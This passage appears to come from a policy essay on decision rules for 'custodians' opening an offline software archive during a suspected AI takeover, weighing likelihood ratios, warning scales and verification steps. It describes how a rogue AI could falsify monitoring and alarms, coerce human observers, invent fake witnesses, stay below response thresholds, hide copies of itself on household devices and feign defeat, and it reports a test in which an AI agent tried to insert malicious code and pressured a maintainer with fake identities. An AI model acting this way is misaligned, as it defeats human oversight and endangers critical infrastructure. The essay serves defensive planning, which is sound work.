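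A missed check-in should count as evidence once the deadline has passed and the observer's backup channel has also failed. The custodians should then send someone to the observer. That person may find the observer ill with flu or the building empty, and either is better evidence than the silence. If several reports go missing at once, the custodians should look for a common cause, such as a snowstorm, before multiplying their likelihood ratios.

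An intruder could also hide a missed check-in by sending the expected report in the observer's place. The dated code numbers make this difficult, but a criminal working for the AI could force an observer to send the right one. A third number for each date, meaning "somebody is forcing me", would let the observer send a warning while appearing to comply.

The best-known system that treated lost contact as evidence of an attack is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. Reliable information about it is scarce, and the National Security Archive says that only Russian declassification could show how it developed. According to the Archive, which cites David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the system was semi-automatic. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a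 deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. On this account, lost contact alone would not have been enough, because the system also required physical signs of an attack and a decision by the officers.

Gruetzemacher suggests a similar default for AI emergencies. If nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure controls, protocols may need to allow the most extreme shutdown to go ahead without further orders. But an intruder on the telephone network could cause that loss of contact, so any such default should also require evidence from outside the network and a decision by people on site.

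### What current emergency plans cover

In 2025, Somani and colleagues reported that there were no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Two groups have since proposed scales that could provide some, but neither scale fully deals with falsified evidence.

The first is from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a Cold War method for detecting preparations for an attack. They list seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Their scale has five warning levels above a baseline of normal operation:

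1. The signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. There are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
3. Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, or one system shows two or more signs.
4. Incidents are widespread, with three or more signs in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.
5. Control has fundamentally failed, and corrective measures do not work.

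The scale lists concealment by the AI as one of the marks of Level 4. But the level rises only when somebody observes something, so a takeover in which the AI falsified the monitoring would leave the level unchanged. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and persistent telemetry, but they do not explain how to check that the telemetry is accurate or specify what people should do at each level.

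*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in August 2026, put three recent sets of incidents at Level 2, including the attack on Hugging Face. The case that worried IST most came from tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. IST counted three warning signs in this case, although its scale lists two in one system as grounds for Level 3. If IST can reasonably disagree with its own scale, people under pressure will too. The fake identities are also a warning to the custodians, because an AI can use the same method to invent witnesses to a takeover.

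Gruetzemacher's framework is closer to a decision rule because it links three classes of severity to particular responses. The mildest class calls for isolating at most one facility, the next for restricting networks and data centres, and the most severe for shutting down critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher requires "extremely high-confidence verification" for the most severe class, but doesn't explain how to obtain it. The framework also covers the possibility that an intruder might compromise the automatic cut-off switches, and recommends that the switches disconnect by default in that case. This protects against an intruder trying to keep systems running, but helps one trying to turn them off.

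Somani and colleagues recommend escalation protocols and regular exercises. Their summary notes that models may behave differently when tested, but does not mention falsified logs or alarms. Two other proposals have similar gaps. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests tying planned responses to tests of dangerous capabilities, which an AI might deliberately fail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by severity rather than by how certain it is that they happened.

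The officials and analysts in RAND's simulated crisis came closest to using a threshold. They did not know who had attacked, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. In the threshold rule, that means looking for steps with a low F. Smith and colleagues list strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But isolating a healthy data centre still does harm, and an intruder could prompt it by forging signs of compromise. The exercise also did not test whether the players would recognise a forged briefing.

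### A rule for opening the archive

The custodians could write their own rule in advance. The table gives a four-step example with invented costs. Each step keeps the earlier ones in force.

| Step | False-alarm cost ÷ miss cost | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1% | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send people to check | 1/200 | 0.5% | None | A specific warning or a missed check-in |
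| 2. Disconnect the archive's offices and use couriers | 1/50 | 2% | 2 | An alarm from a monitor outside the suspect network |
| 3. Rebuild one small waterworks | 1 | 50% | 99 | Two different kinds of evidence, one of them read by hand |
| 4. Rebuild hospitals and power companies | 10 | 91% | 990 | Three kinds of evidence from different places, with sealed verdicts |

For steps 3 and 4, the custodians should again use write-once discs, made on a clean, disconnected computer, instead of the archive drives. Opening the archive is still partly irreversible, because an intruder that gets hold of a disc can study the software for flaws.

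The opening case shows how the rule works. A caller reports a takeover, but the status pages and the experts' emails contradict the report. This contradicting evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the probability of a takeover stays at 1%, which is enough for step 1. When the three probes then raise their alarms, the probability rises to 21%, and the custodians take step 2.

Next, a technician at a waterworks in another city finds two mechanical gauges that contradict the control-room screen. The custodians think they would find this in 10% of takeovers and 0.5% of other cases, since an ordinary criminal could also have attacked the waterworks. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the probability of a takeover rises to 84%, and the custodians take step 3. Finally, investigators start computers at five unrelated organisations from clean discs and find the same hidden program on all of them.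 Widespread criminal software could explain that too, so the custodians give this finding a likelihood ratio of only 10. The probability reaches 98%, which is enough for step 4.

Step 4 is rightly hard to justify. It requires a likelihood ratio of 990, which is possible only if the chance of seeing all the evidence without a takeover is below about 0.1%. The custodians could rarely be confident that the chance is that low if all the evidence passed through one person, supplier or cable.

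The harm from each kind of mistake also differs from site to site. A hospital whose computers have already been down for two days loses little when someone switches them off. If a miss there would be five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting falls to 17%, and an estimate of 21% is enough. But an intruder that wanted the archive's software could crash a hospital's computers to lower that threshold. The custodians should therefore send such a hospital only the discs it needs, and keep one complete copy of the archive shut whatever the evidence.

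An intruder might instead trigger steps 1 and 2 repeatedly. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. The custodians can limit the damage by treating site visits as routine drills and setting a date to review each disconnection, since one that causes little disruption over three days may cause a great deal over three months.

A quieter intruder would try to stay below the thresholds. If it knew that a contradicted gauge leads to step 3, for example, it could leave the waterworks alone. The custodians should therefore keep the table on paper, choose some inspection sites by rolling dice, and vary what the inspectors measure.

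An attacker might also try to influence the numbers in the table, for example by emailing the custodians a persuasive study showing that takeovers are nearly impossible or that rebuilding a hospital costs less than they thought. The custodians should change the numbers only at scheduled, in-person meetings, never during an alarm. It would also help to separate the people who judge whether an attack is happening from those who respond to it, as Hart and Goldwater advised for missile warning. An intruder that deceived the observers would then still have to get past the responders.

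The custodians also need a rule for ending the emergency. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that watches the news and revives it when people relax their precautions. After a confirmed takeover, the AI has reason to appear defeated, so a quiet network is again weak evidence that it is gone. The custodians should reconnect rebuilt sites one at a time, starting with those that would do the least harm if the AI came back.
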